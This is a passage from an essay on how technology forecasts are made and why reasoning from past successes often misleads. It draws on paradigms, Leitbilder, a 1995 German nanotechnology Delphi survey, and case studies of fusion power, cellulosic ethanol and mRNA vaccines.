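The whole ranking is based on examples, with no count of how often each type has succeeded. Assigning a case to a type also depends on which similarity the forecaster relied on, and fusion energy is used as an example of both type 3 and type 6. The classification is therefore more useful for questioning a forecast than for estimating its probability. A panel can ask what already exists, which similarity the forecast relies on, and whether the people who see that similarity are in a position to judge it.

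### Technological paradigms

Judging similarity takes training, and people in the same field tend to learn the same judgements. Meyer and Kuusi take this idea from Giovanni Dosi, who in 1982 extended Thomas Kuhn's notion of a scientific paradigm to technology. Dosi's technological paradigm combines an exemplar, an artefact that engineers try to improve, with rules of thumb for improving it. Engineers learn from it which directions to pursue and which to neglect. In microelectronics, for example, the exemplar is the silicon chip and the most productive rule has been to make its transistors smaller, which gives engineers little reason to work on vacuum tubes.

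Dosi thought that most technical change consists of small improvements within a paradigm, and that breakthroughs that start a new paradigm are rare. Kuusi describes a paradigm as a "shared generalization language" because it lets the people working within it agree on which inferences are reasonable. That language includes failures as well as successes, since people learn from failures which resemblances are misleading.

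Paradigms make forecasts within a field easier to defend, but they do not help much in predicting the next paradigm. STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* notes that Dosi could offer no mathematical model for predicting or engineering a paradigm, because economic and institutional forces help select it and their outcome is not fixed in advance. This agrees with MacIntyre's view that radically new concepts are the hardest to predict. Forecasters who share a paradigm may also share its blind spots, which surveying a hundred of them will not correct.

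### From bootlegging to bandwagon

New paradigms often begin with a few people whom their colleagues do not take seriously. Michael Rappa named two stages in the growth of such a field in *Bandwagons, bootlegging and grapevines* (1990), and developed the idea with Koenraad Debackere in 1994. During bootlegging, a few researchers work on similar problems with little money and often against criticism. Because they need funding to produce the results that would win them funding, they work without their managers' full knowledge until the idea looks convincing. In the bandwagon stage that follows, the number of researchers rises very quickly, the newcomers found journals and hold conferences, and companies begin to recruit them. Meyer and Kuusi compare bootlegging to a weak signal and the bandwagon to a strong one that planners have to take into account.

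Rappa and Debackere (1991), in *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, studied this change in neural networks, systems of many simple connected units that learn from data. Influential researchers had criticised an early version, the perceptron, as fundamentally flawed, and in the early 1970s perhaps a few hundred people worldwide still worked on neural networks. By the end of the 1980s, several thousand did. Rappa and Debackere link the change to networks with several layers, better simulation tools, progress in neurobiology, and a group that promoted parallel distributed processing.

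A questionnaire went to researchers who had published on neural networks in 1988 or 1989, and 720 replied, 38 per cent of those it reached. A quarter of the respondents were classed as pioneers because they had entered the field before it became respectable. Compared with the rest, the pioneers said they had been influenced more by intellectual interest and less by the opinions of leading researchers, the availability of funding and the size of the field. Among respondents at academic institutions, nearly 70 per cent of the pioneers had started as students, compared with about 54 per cent of the later arrivals.

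A forecaster might therefore spot a new field early by watching what doctoral students choose to work on. But the survey reached only people who were still publishing after the field had succeeded, so it missed pioneers who had given up and everyone in fields that never attracted many researchers. Rappa and Debackere found the same pattern of long neglect followed by rapid growth in each of the roughly dozen fields they had examined. But critics also rightly ignore many ideas, and without a matching sample of failed fields, nobody can tell how often a neglected field goes on to succeed.

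Neural networks grew unexpectedly again, as they had in the 1980s, after a network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) describes this growth in popularity as rapid and unpredictable. Neural networks had by then been a recognised field for more than two decades, so forecasters could easily see that the field existed, but they had no way to tell that its importance was about to change.

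The size of a field can also mislead forecasters. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, observe that "nanotechnology" served as an umbrella term for existing work in physics, chemistry and biochemistry. When chemists add the word to grant applications for work they already do, the field looks larger even though the research hasn't changed.

### The Leitbild

Before a field has a product, its members need some way to keep working toward the same goal. Kuusi and Meyer explain this with the German word *Leitbild*, a guiding image of a future technology. Examples include the "electronic superhighway" of the 1990s and the "hydrogen economy", in which hydrogen would replace fossil fuels in much of daily life.

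Meyer and Kuusi take their account of how a Leitbild works from the German researchers Lutz Marz and Meinolf Dierkes. As guidance, a Leitbild gives people a shared goal, directs them towards it over a long period, and lets different professions work in the same direction. As an image, it stimulates thought, gives each person something to focus on, and holds a group together. If the Leitbild is the hydrogen economy, for example, a chemist can work on fuel cells while a car designer makes room for a tank and an official drafts safety rules for filling stations. All three prepare for the same future without being told to, and Kuusi and Meyer therefore count these self-organising pressures as part of the concept.

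A Leitbild differs from a vision because a vision belongs to a particular person or organisation. Several companies may adopt the same Leitbild but have quite different visions of how to profit from it. An emerging paradigm usually contains several competing Leitbilder, and one of them often comes to dominate once a bandwagon effect begins.

### Expectations that help to fulfil themselves

A guiding image that directs money and talent towards a technology may help to produce that technology. A forecast may then come true because people coordinated their work, rather than because the forecaster knew anything about the future. In *Sociology of Expectations*, Hudson gives the example of Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who directed government research during the Second World War. In his 1945 essay "As We May Think", Bush imagined a desk that would store a person's books and records on microfilm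 and let the reader link one item to another. Hudson argues that the essay looks like a prediction of the internet partly because it inspired people who later built the internet. The influence is clearest for hypertext, the linking of documents, since the computing pioneers Douglas Engelbart and Ted Nelson both acknowledged a debt to Bush.

Borup and Konrad describe a cycle in which a vague promise attracts attention, sponsors turn it into specific requirements, and researchers get money and time to meet them. The researchers' results make the next promise more definite, and after several rounds the gap between promise and technology may close. According to Carrigan (2019), in *The consequences of our expectations*, the sociologist Jens Beckert likewise argues that shared expectations coordinate people under uncertainty. For example, a supplier will invest in parts for a machine that does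 not yet exist if it believes that other companies are investing in the rest.

Belief cannot make an unworkable technology work, though. Borup and Konrad also describe cycles of hype and disappointment, as in biotechnology and information technology, in which expectations suddenly stop coordinating people's efforts. The hydrogen car is a good test because it had powerful support. In 2003 President George W. Bush proposed 1.2 billion dollars for research on hydrogen vehicles, and several large carmakers already had programmes. The shared vision helped bring working hydrogen cars to market, but buyers chose battery cars in far greater numbers, and the transport system it depicted did not emerge.

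A successful forecast of a well-funded technology is therefore only weak evidence of foreknowledge, but it is some evidence, because somebody judged correctly that the technology could work. The evidence is stronger when a group that did not share the expectation reached the same result. For example, researchers at GCHQ and at MIT discovered the RSA encryption method independently, since secrecy prevented one discovery from inspiring the other. By adding money and people, coordination can make a forecast more likely to be right about *whether* or *when* a technology will be made, but those people still have to find out *what* design will work.

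Havas sees this power of a shared vision as an advantage of foresight, but planners still have to choose the vision in advance. Coggle's *green hydrogen research proposal*, a set of notes on a site for shared diagrams, cites Frans Berkhout's criticism that the idea of a Leitbild is too fragile a basis for policy because researchers can trace a Leitbild's effects only afterwards. The notes also mention research by Malcolm Eames and colleagues, who found that the general vision of a hydrogen economy met opposition once planners turned it into concrete projects.

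Kuusi and Meyer (2007), in *Anticipating technological breakthroughs*, tried to identify an important Leitbild early. They assumed that carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, would be central to a new paradigm, and looked for groups of related patents by bibliographic coupling. This method links documents that cite the same earlier work, on the theory that they probably address related problems. It led them to NRAM, a memory chip from the American company Nantero that would use nanotubes to keep data without power. NRAM seemed to them to be an important emerging Leitbild, with uses in mobile phones, music players and digital cameras.

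Flash memory went on to dominate all three products. Bibliographic coupling had correctly identified a company with a coherent research programme, but a company's patents mainly show what it hopes to make and reveal little about how fast an established rival will improve. One disappointing case does not discredit the method, but it lends some support to Berkhout's criticism.

### Epistemic utility

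Investors, managers and ministries often have to act before they know which guiding image will succeed. Kuusi adapted the idea of utility from investment theory and used the term *epistemic utility* for how good an option looks to someone deciding whether to start developing it. The higher it is for a person or organisation, the more reasonable it is for them to start.

Meyer and Kuusi say that epistemic utility depends on four things. An investor considering a new battery would ask what impacts it might have, how much the people affected would value or dislike those impacts, which techniques are available for making it, and how reliable the answers to these questions are. During bootlegging, the answers look good to a few champions and poor to everyone else. As the champions achieve small successes, the option begins to look better to ordinary investors and researchers, and the bandwagon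 starts when most of them think it is time to begin.

Meyer and Kuusi draw practical advice for companies from this. If only one employee believes in a new technology, but that employee is reasonable and will take an economic risk on the project, the company has grounds for starting a venture with them. Raimo Lovio found that Finnish electronics companies did this in the 1980s. The company can also let the employee continue quietly as long as new results keep persuading more colleagues. To follow this advice, managers have to judge the employee and the employee's financial stake, which they may be able to do even when they cannot judge the science.

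National Delphi surveys collect rough substitutes for the four elements. Experts rate how important a topic is and identify the technical, financial or other obstacles it faces. They also state how certain they are of the dates they forecast and how much they know about the subject. Meyer and Kuusi object that the importance scale gives experts no way to mark a technology as feasible but undesirable, so the organisers in effect assume that every item is worth having. The Japanese survey of 2001 partly corrected this by including questions about harm to the environment, safety and morals.

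Epistemic utility describes what people believe about a technology, and they can come to think better of it for bad reasons. When investors join a field because others have, the technology looks better to the next investor even though nobody has learned anything new about it. A forecaster who treats the rising ratings as independent evidence counts the same early enthusiasm several times.

### Ten nanotechnology forecasts from 1995

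Meyer and Kuusi applied their model to a German survey known as the mini-Delphi. Cuhls, Breiner and Grupp (1996) published its results for the federal research ministry in *Delphi-Bericht 1995 zur Entwicklung von Wissenschaft und Technik*. Part of the survey dealt with nanotechnology, which involves making and controlling structures at the scale of nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre. Meyer and Kuusi grouped ten topics from this part under five Leitbilder and assigned each Leitbild a type of inference.

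| Leitbild and type of inference | Forecast | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Nano-resolution tools (type 1) | A surface-analysis method that picks out one kind of atom is in practical use | 2001–05 |
| | Chemists use scanning tunnelling techniques for reactions and synthesis with single atoms or molecules | 2006–10 |
| Nanomaterials (type 2) | Chemists can make substances with new functions by combining types of bond at the atomic level | 2006–10 |
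| | Manufacturers make nanostructured materials with predetermined properties | 2001–05 |
| Ultra-thin films (type 4) | Materials and chip components whose composition varies from one atomic layer to the next are in wide use | 2006–10 |
| | Researchers develop organic hybrid composites by controlling layers one molecule thick | 2006–10 |
| Biomimetics (type 3) | Researchers develop organic–inorganic composites with elements a few to a few dozen nanometres across | 2001–10 |
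| | Researchers develop organic molecular materials by natural self-organisation | 2006–10 |
| Direct control of atoms (type 5) | Researchers develop electronic components made of artificial "super atoms" | 2006–10 |
| | Atomic switches and similar devices are in practical use, and are faster and more reliable than solid-state components | 2011–15 |

The experts put only one topic beyond 2010, and it belongs to a type that Meyer and Kuusi consider weakly grounded. That fits their ranking, but six of the ten topics received the same window of 2006 to 2010, so the dates hardly distinguish the types. Meyer and Kuusi also assigned the types after the survey, so the experts may have reasoned differently.

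The repeated rounds and the choice of topics both encouraged agreement. *Technik-Visionen nach der Jahrtausendwende* (1995) notes that Germany's larger survey of 1993 kept closely to the Japanese questionnaire. When German and Japanese experts gave similar answers, they did so partly because the organisers had asked them about much the same possible developments.

The forecasts about single-molecule chemistry, nanostructured materials and atomic switches represent three different types of inference, and all their dates have passed.

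#### Chemistry with single molecules, expected 2006–10

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre above a surface and measures a tiny electric current between them. The current changes steeply with distance, so the instrument can map individual atoms, and the tip can also move them. In 1989 Don Eigler at IBM began arranging 35 xenon atoms to spell the company's name, so the experts of 1995 were extending a technique that already worked.

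In 2000, Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues in Berlin used such a tip to carry out every step of a chemical reaction. They removed the iodine atoms from two molecules of iodobenzene, pushed the remaining rings together and joined them into a molecule of biphenyl. In 2019, researchers at IBM and Oxford used a similar instrument to make a ring of 18 carbon atoms. If "in use" means use in research, the forecast came true several years early.

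If the forecast was about production, it failed and will probably remain wrong for this method. A gram of biphenyl contains about 4 × 10²¹ molecules, so a microscope that made one molecule every second would need more than a hundred trillion years to make a gram. The type 1 inference about what the tool could do was sound, but the wording of the forecast included no required quantity.

#### Nanostructured materials, expected 2001–05

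By the mid-2000s, customers could buy cars with scratch-resistant paint containing tiny ceramic particles, and clothes with dirt-repellent nanoscale finishes. On an ordinary reading, the forecast came true on time, but it was very easy to satisfy because sunscreen makers had used extremely fine particles of titanium dioxide before the survey. Meyer and Kuusi note that chemists had long worked with nanoparticles in colloids (fine particles dispersed in another substance), and that not everything "nano" is new.

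"Predetermined properties" could be read more strictly, to mean that manufacturers choose a property first and then design a structure to produce it. Quantum dots, which are semiconductor crystals a few nanometres across, come close to meeting this test. Their size determines the colour of light they emit, so a chemist can choose the colour by controlling how large they grow. Laboratories could buy them for labelling cells in the early 2000s, and television makers began to use them in 2013. For most materials, however, researchers still cannot start from any desired property and calculate a structure that a factory can make. The experts were right about a broad class of products, but their forecast gave an investor little help in choosing one.

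#### Atomic switches, expected 2011–15

The survey described devices in which moving a small number of atoms performs logic or stores data. Eigler had demonstrated such a switch in 1991 by moving a single xenon atom back and forth between a surface and a microscope tip. Hartmann (2000), a physicist at Saarland University, wrote that a basic scientific finding usually takes 10 to 15 years to become a mass technology. By that rule, Eigler's switch would have become one between 2001 and 2006, earlier than the experts expected. Hartmann also wrote that it was uncertain whether electronic components could keep shrinking from about 2012, which gave researchers a reason to look for replacements at about the time the experts named.

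Atomic switches now exist as products. NanoBridge, a technology from the Japanese company NEC, uses a switch between two metal wires in a chip. A voltage draws copper ions into the gap until they form a bridge, and an opposite voltage dissolves it. The switch keeps its position without power. In an interview with NEC, Tadahiko Sugibayashi, who runs NanoBridge Semiconductor, says that this greatly reduces the power used by a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits customers can configure. CDRinfo reports that NEC began making samples and that radiation and electromagnetic noise rarely disturb the switches, which suits them to satellites and robots. In January 2019, Japan launched a satellite carrying one of the chips for a test in orbit. Siemens (2026) announced in September that NanoBridge Semiconductor had adopted its design software for two chip families, and I-Connect007 names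 aerospace, cars and critical infrastructure as NanoBridge Semiconductor's intended markets.

On that evidence the forecast was several years too early. It looks more accurate if one counts the small memory chips that the American company Adesto began selling in the early 2010s, which store data by growing and dissolving a metal filament. Whether they count depends on how many atoms make a "small number". On a stricter reading, the forecast has still not come true, because it also required the devices to be faster and more reliable than solid-state components. Resistance to radiation is one kind of reliability, but the atomic switches in a NanoBridge chip only connect ordinary transistors, which still do the calculating. Transistor makers also kept shrinking their products after 2012, so there was less need for a replacement than expected.

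Meyer and Kuusi had classed the forecast as an inference from a promising technique, using microscopes to control atoms directly, to a promising target. Factories reached part of that target by building the switches with chip-industry methods instead. A voltage moves the copper ions, so no microscope has to place them. The experts could name the function years in advance, but the technique they had most reason to expect did not lead to the product.

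The result also shows how hard it is to separate foresight from coordination. From 1989 to 1994, a Japanese government programme funded a project on handling single atoms, led by the physicist Masakazu Aono, who later helped to develop the atomic switch. Researchers in Japan were therefore already working towards atomic-scale electronics when the German experts gave their dates. The experts may have judged correctly where physics would lead, or noticed what researchers in a large programme were trying to achieve.

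## Why resemblance to past successes is weak evidence

Atomic switches reached the market, but by a different route from the one that made them look likely in 1995. The German experts relied on a real resemblance to an old technique, but it did not show which features of that technique the new one would keep. Anyone who reasons from a past success has this problem, because any two technologies are alike in some ways and different in others.

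### Positive, negative and neutral analogy

In an analogical argument, we infer from known similarities between two things that the second also has some further feature of the first. In the 1960s the British philosopher Mary Hesse analysed such arguments using terms that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. The known similarities form the *positive analogy* and the known differences the *negative analogy*. The *neutral analogy* consists of features of the first thing that the second may or may not share, and it always includes the feature being inferred.

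Benjamin Franklin's argument for the lightning rod relied on resemblance. In 1749 he listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the electrical fluid, but nobody knew whether it attracted lightning. Franklin thought it probably did and asked for an experiment, which proved him right.

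Counting similarities is an unreliable way to judge an analogy, because some similarities make the conclusion less probable. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is freezing, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold hinders life, so this extra similarity makes life on present-day Mars less probable.

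Hesse therefore required a causal link between the shared features and the inferred one, and no known difference in anything essential to that link. Franklin's argument fails the first test because he knew of no such link, so the rule is too strict. Paul Bartha (2010) proposed a looser rule, under which the reasoner must state what connects the features in the first case, then check that the second case lacks nothing the connection depends on. John Norton doubts that any general rule will work and thinks each analogy rests on particular facts about the things compared. If he is right, a foresight panel cannot score resemblances without studying the technology itself.

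An analogy may also show that an idea is worth testing without showing that it will probably work. That was enough for Franklin, whose experiment needed little more than a metal rod. Such an analogy is much less useful to a government when the only convincing test is to build a reactor that costs billions.

### Which properties carry over

Even a long run of successes does not settle which of their shared properties future successes will have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) describes the best-known version of this problem, which the American philosopher Nelson Goodman posed with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence supports two conflicting predictions about emeralds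 first examined after that date, that they will be green and that they will be blue. Goodman called a property *projectible* if past cases give reason to expect it in new ones. Green seems projectible and grue does not, but the evidence alone cannot explain why.

Engineers face less artificial versions of the same problem. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. Its early flights were equally consistent with "the cabin withstands pressure" and "the cabin withstands pressure for its first several hundred flights". In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air, after about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights, because repeated pressurisation had cracked the metal.

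De Havilland's engineers knew about metal fatigue and had tested a section of the cabin through some 16,000 cycles of pressure. But they had earlier loaded the same section far beyond its working pressure, which happened to make it more resistant to fatigue than the cabins in service. They expected cabins that had not been loaded that way to last as long.

Goodman's answer was to trust *entrenched* terms, those that people have often projected successfully before. Howard Kahane argued in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022, first published in 1965) that this does not solve the problem. Even if it did, it would be of limited use for new technology. People have used "green" for thousands of years, but in 1952 nobody had much experience of projecting anything about pressurised cabins at jet altitudes.

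### Choosing the comparison group

A forecaster who distrusts a single analogy can count how often similar projects have succeeded. But every project belongs to many groups, and the success rate depends on which one the forecaster picks. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. In 2007, a forecaster judging how well a factory would make ethanol from straw could have compared it with existing ethanol plants, nearly all of which worked. The forecaster could equally have chosen factories that applied a new process to a bulky raw material, many of which ran far below capacity.

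*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce this problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. A ministry that funds hundreds of small battery projects can therefore learn from their results which groupings predict success, but one deciding whether to back a single new kind of reactor has no such results to learn from.

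### Why breakthroughs are the hard case

When a goal requires a breakthrough, earlier successes either did not face its main obstacle or faced a milder form of it. Otherwise, their methods would also work for the new goal. The old and new cases may therefore have many similarities and still differ in what matters most, which is how hard that obstacle is to overcome.

Resemblance can still show that a goal is worth reaching, and much of what people learned from the earlier success may carry over. Fission engineers learned how to shield people from neutrons and turn nuclear heat into electricity, and a fusion plant will need both skills. But they did not learn from their reactors how to hold a gas at 100 million degrees, which fusion also requires.

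### From the hydrogen bomb to fusion power

Fission splits heavy nuclei, and fusion joins light ones. The first fission bomb exploded in July 1945, and in June 1954 a Soviet fission reactor at Obninsk began to supply a power grid. The United States tested its first full-scale fusion device in November 1952. If fusion had also taken nine years to go from a bomb to a power station, the first fusion power station would have opened in 1961, but none has opened yet.

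Meyer and Kuusi, who trust this type of inference least, write that many energy users expected the fusion bomb to lead to commercial power, as the fission bomb had, and paid for research on that basis. Fusion power was attractive because its fuel is abundant. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says seawater contains enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen usable as fusion fuel, to meet current world energy demand for 26 billion years.

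Hesse's terms show where the analogy was weak. An informed physicist in the mid-1950s could have drawn up this comparison:

| Feature | Fission | Fusion | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases millions of times more energy per kilogram than coal | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Has worked in a bomb | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Can start in cold fuel | Yes | No | Negative |
| Solid materials can hold the fuel while it reacts | Yes | No | Negative |
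| Can run a power station | Yes | Unknown | Neutral |

The two negative entries have the same cause. The neutrons that drive fission can enter a nucleus at any temperature. In fusion, two nuclei must move extremely fast to overcome their electrical repulsion and meet. According to The New Indian Express' *The race to unlock near-limitless fusion energy*, the usual fuel must reach roughly 100 to 150 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles that no solid container can hold. A hydrogen bomb avoids this problem because a fission explosion compresses and heats the fuel, which burns before it can fly apart. A power station has to control the process and repeat or sustain it for years.

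The supposed sequence from bomb to reactor also doesn't match the history of fission. Enrico Fermi's group ran the first fission reactor in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before the first bomb, and later reactors made the plutonium for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The fission bomb was therefore not a step toward controlled fission, which was in some ways easier to achieve.

In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson calculated the conditions a fusion reactor would need. In modern terms, at about 150 million degrees, the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre multiplied by the number of seconds the plasma keeps its heat must reach roughly 2 × 10²⁰. A magnetic machine might hold 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, hundreds of thousands of times fewer than the molecules in the same volume of air, so it would have to keep the heat in for about two seconds.

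Confining plasma for even two seconds is hard because it escapes in many ways. In a Z-pinch, a simple early design, a strong current runs through a column of plasma and creates a magnetic field that squeezes it. If the column bends slightly, the field becomes stronger on the inside of the bend and pushes the bend further out, so a small kink quickly destroys the column. Hackaday's *Fueling up for fusion* (2021) says that the failure of such designs ended the 1950s belief that fusion power was only a few years away.

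Meyer and Kuusi say that technical experts in the early 1950s were surely aware of the huge difficulties of controlling fusion, and that some opportunistically took the money anyway. Lawson's calculation gives some support to the first claim, but many experts were hopeful. The physicist Homi Bhabha, who presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in 1955, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In 1958 John Cockcroft said he was 90 per cent certain that ZETA, a British pinch machine, had produced fusion, but his laboratory had to withdraw the claim within months.

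### Seventy years of dates

Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, recalls 60 years of briefings in which a fusion reactor was said to be ten years away after ten years of research, twenty years away after twenty, and thirty years away after thirty. More than 60 years into fusion research, Do the Math's *Nuclear Fusion* (2012) still put success decades away.

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy*, collected 45 statements published between 1986 and 2022 about when fusion plants would arrive. A straight line fitted to them suggests that the expected wait for a first plant supplying electricity shrank by about 2.5 years per decade, and the wait for a commercial plant by 4.3 years. The paper presents this as progress, but the wait would shrink by ten years per decade if the predicted date stayed the same. Neither trend is statistically significant.

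By their better-fitting curved models, scientists around 1993 expected fusion in 19.3 years, compared with 28.3 around 2003, 27.8 around 2013 and 17.8 in 2023. The target dates were therefore about 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041. The date slipped by almost three decades and then stopped moving. That may be a sign that forecasts have improved, although about a dozen of the 45 statements merely repeat the joke that fusion is always some number of years away. In Gizmodo's *Why is fusion energy always 10 years away*, Takeda, identified as chief strategist of a fusion start-up, repeats the optimistic reading.

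### Ignition and the position in 2026

On 5 December 2022 the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, got more energy out of a fusion target than the laser put in. NIF's beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, which gives off X-rays that crush a capsule of fuel. *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* (Kritcher, 2023) reports that 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced more than 3.1 megajoules of fusion energy in a burn lasting 90 trillionths of a second. The facility drew 300 to 400 megajoules or more from the grid for the shot, so the fusion energy was about 1 per cent of the electricity used.

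The method is closer to a hydrogen bomb than to a magnetic reactor, since X-rays from a fission explosion compress the bomb's fusion fuel in a similar way. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025) lists support for the programme that maintains American nuclear weapons among the benefits of ignition. Because of the similarity, the bomb was a fair guide to how fusion fuel could ignite in a laboratory, though confirming this took 70 years, but it was little help in predicting how soon anyone could sell the energy.

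NIF has since improved on that result. IFPiLM's *Igniting the future* gives the record as 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, in April 2025, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) still cited it in March 2026. The New Indian Express reports an eleventh ignition, with 7.9 megajoules, in June. A future plant could use far more efficient lasers than NIF's. If its laser turned 10 per cent of the electricity it used into light, a two-megajoule shot would need about 20 megajoules of electricity. A plant that converted 40 per cent of its heat into electricity would need about 50 megajoules of fusion energy per shot just to run the laser, about six times the record. It would also have to fire several times a second. More immediately, Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, reports that growing damage to NIF's optics had forced a temporary limit on laser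 energy.

Magnetic machines have made progress too. France's WEST sustained a hydrogen plasma for 1,337 seconds, but the run did not meet Lawson's condition, because heat leaks out of such a plasma in far less time and heaters have to keep replacing it. The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems expects its machine SPARC to be the second in the world to achieve net fusion energy, as Shankland (2026) writes for the company in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*.

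No fusion experiment has yet produced more electricity than it consumed, according to Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă”*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the *Financial Times*. Investors still put a record $3.8 billion into fusion start-ups in the first eight months of 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Fusione nucleare, Helion venderà energia a Microsoft già nel 2028* reports that the start-up Helion has agreed to sell fusion electricity to Microsoft in 2028, and that Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans a power plant for the early 2030s. Commercial plants based on ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, are not due before the 2060s. ITER's chief scientist, Alain Bécoulet, told the *Financial Times* that no fusion plant will connect to a grid in the next five to ten years.

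The 1950s inference that fusion power would come may still prove correct, but its timing is already off by more than sixty years.

### From maize to straw

Fusion faced an obstacle in basic physics. Cellulosic ethanol, made from straw, maize stalks, grass or wood, looked much closer to an existing product. In 2007 American factories made about 6.5 billion gallons of ethanol from maize grain, four times as much as in 2000. The new fuel would be the same molecule, still made from sugar by yeast, and would go into the same cars. Even the raw material was similar, since starch and cellulose are both long chains of glucose.

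In 2006 President George W. Bush set a goal of making this new ethanol practical and competitive within six years. The Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007 required fuel suppliers to use 100 million gallons of cellulosic biofuel in 2010, 500 million in 2012 and 16 billion in 2022. Congress did not treat success as certain. The act also required the Environmental Protection Agency to lower these amounts in any year when production would fall short.

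Producers made about 20,000 gallons of cellulosic fuel in 2012. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had required 8.65 million, and a federal court struck that figure down because the law called for a neutral prediction and the EPA had set a number meant to encourage the industry. For 2022, the EPA cut the target from 16 billion gallons to 630 million, or 4 per cent of the original. Almost all of that was gas from landfills, farms and sewage works, which the EPA had begun to count as cellulosic fuel in 2014. Cellulosic ethanol peaked at about 10 million gallons a year, less than a thousandth of the original 2022 target. Maize ethanol grew to about 15 billion gallons a year, roughly as planned.

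The trouble was that cellulose is much harder to break down than starch, although the chemical difference between them is small. Plants store starch as food, and enzymes easily break apart its loosely packed chains of glucose. In cellulose, which holds the plant up, the glucose units join at a different angle, so the chains lie straight and pack into tight fibres, surrounded by a tough substance called lignin. A factory must first break this structure open with heat, steam or acid, a step called pretreatment, and then use much more enzyme than starch requires. Pretreatment also creates by-products that poison yeast and releases some sugar that ordinary yeast cannot ferment.

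Three large cellulosic ethanol plants opened in the American Midwest in 2014 and 2015. Abengoa's plant in Kansas stopped within about a year, as its parent company ran out of money, and DuPont closed its Iowa plant in 2017. POET-DSM, also in Iowa, struggled with pretreatment, announced in 2017 that it had solved the problem, and halted commercial production two years later, blaming federal biofuel policy. Bales of stalks also brought in dirt and stones, unlike maize kernels, which pour cleanly from a silo. The three plants had a combined planned capacity of 75 million gallons a year, or an average of 25 million each. Meeting the 2022 target would have required 640 plants of that size.

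Economics also played a part. Oil prices fell in 2014, and most American petrol contained no more than 10 per cent ethanol, which maize could already supply. But neither explains why working plants produced less than planned.

A forecaster in 2007 could have found a warning in a better comparison group, the 44 chemical and fuel plants that Edward Merrow and colleagues at RAND studied in 1981. Many of these were the first of their kind. In the team's statistical model, each new step in a process cut output in the second half-year of operation by about 10 per cent of planned capacity, and handling solids cut it by a further 18 per cent. A cellulosic plant handles solids and has three new steps: pretreatment, the breakdown of cellulose by enzymes and the fermentation of the unfamiliar sugars. By this estimate, it would lose nearly half its planned capacity compared with a similar plant that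 had no new steps and handled only liquids and gases.

### A generalisation that held

Messenger RNA vaccines against Covid-19 show that reasoning from earlier work can succeed very well. Messenger RNA carries instructions for making a protein, and these vaccines use it to make cells produce a harmless piece of the virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and a volunteer received the first dose of Moderna's vaccine on 16 March. By the end of the year, large trials had shown that Moderna's vaccine and the one from BioNTech and Pfizer each prevented about 95 per cent of symptomatic cases.

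Researchers had overcome the main obstacles to mRNA vaccines one at a time before the pandemic. The body attacks foreign mRNA, but Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported in 2005 that a small chemical change to its building blocks makes the reaction much weaker. mRNA also breaks down quickly and does not enter cells easily, but tiny fat particles can protect and deliver it. In 2018, American regulators approved a drug that used such particles to deliver another kind of RNA. Researchers working on related coronaviruses had learned how to keep the spike protein in the right shape, and companies had tried mRNA vaccines against influenza and rabies in small human trials. To make a vaccine for the new virus, companies mainly had to change the mRNA sequence, and most of the chemistry and manufacturing stayed the same.

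An observer in January 2020 could therefore have seen that researchers had already overcome each known technical obstacle to an mRNA vaccine, at least separately. By contrast, no machine in 1955 had confined a fusion plasma well enough, and no factory in 2007 was turning straw into cheap ethanol. The observer could reasonably have given the vaccine better odds than fusion or straw ethanol.

The Covid-19 vaccine's 95 per cent efficacy was a surprise. Regulators had never approved an mRNA vaccine, and no one knew whether this one would protect people from disease. Earlier vaccines, the most obvious comparison, were also a misleading guide to development time. The fastest until then, against mumps, had taken about four years. This one was faster because governments paid for factories before the trials ended, and the virus spread so widely that the trials produced results quickly.

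The success of the first Covid-19 mRNA vaccines did not extend to all mRNA vaccines. The German company CureVac tested one against Covid-19 without the chemical change that Karikó and Weissman had found, and in 2021 it reported an efficacy of only 48 per cent. The vaccine was also given at a lower dose and tested against newer variants, so the missing change may not fully explain the result. In 2025 Moderna's mRNA vaccine against cytomegalovirus, a common virus that can harm unborn children, failed its main trial, although the company's Covid-19 vaccine had worked very well. Cytomegalovirus stays in the body for life and has many ways of evading immunity, and earlier vaccines against it had also disappointed.

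Asking whether anyone has already overcome the main obstacle seems to separate successes from failures better than counting similarities to past successes. But the right question is easier to ask once the outcome is known, and a handful of cases cannot show how often the answer would mislead. Some obstacles also appear only at full scale, as the operators of the straw plants found.

### The generalisations people forget

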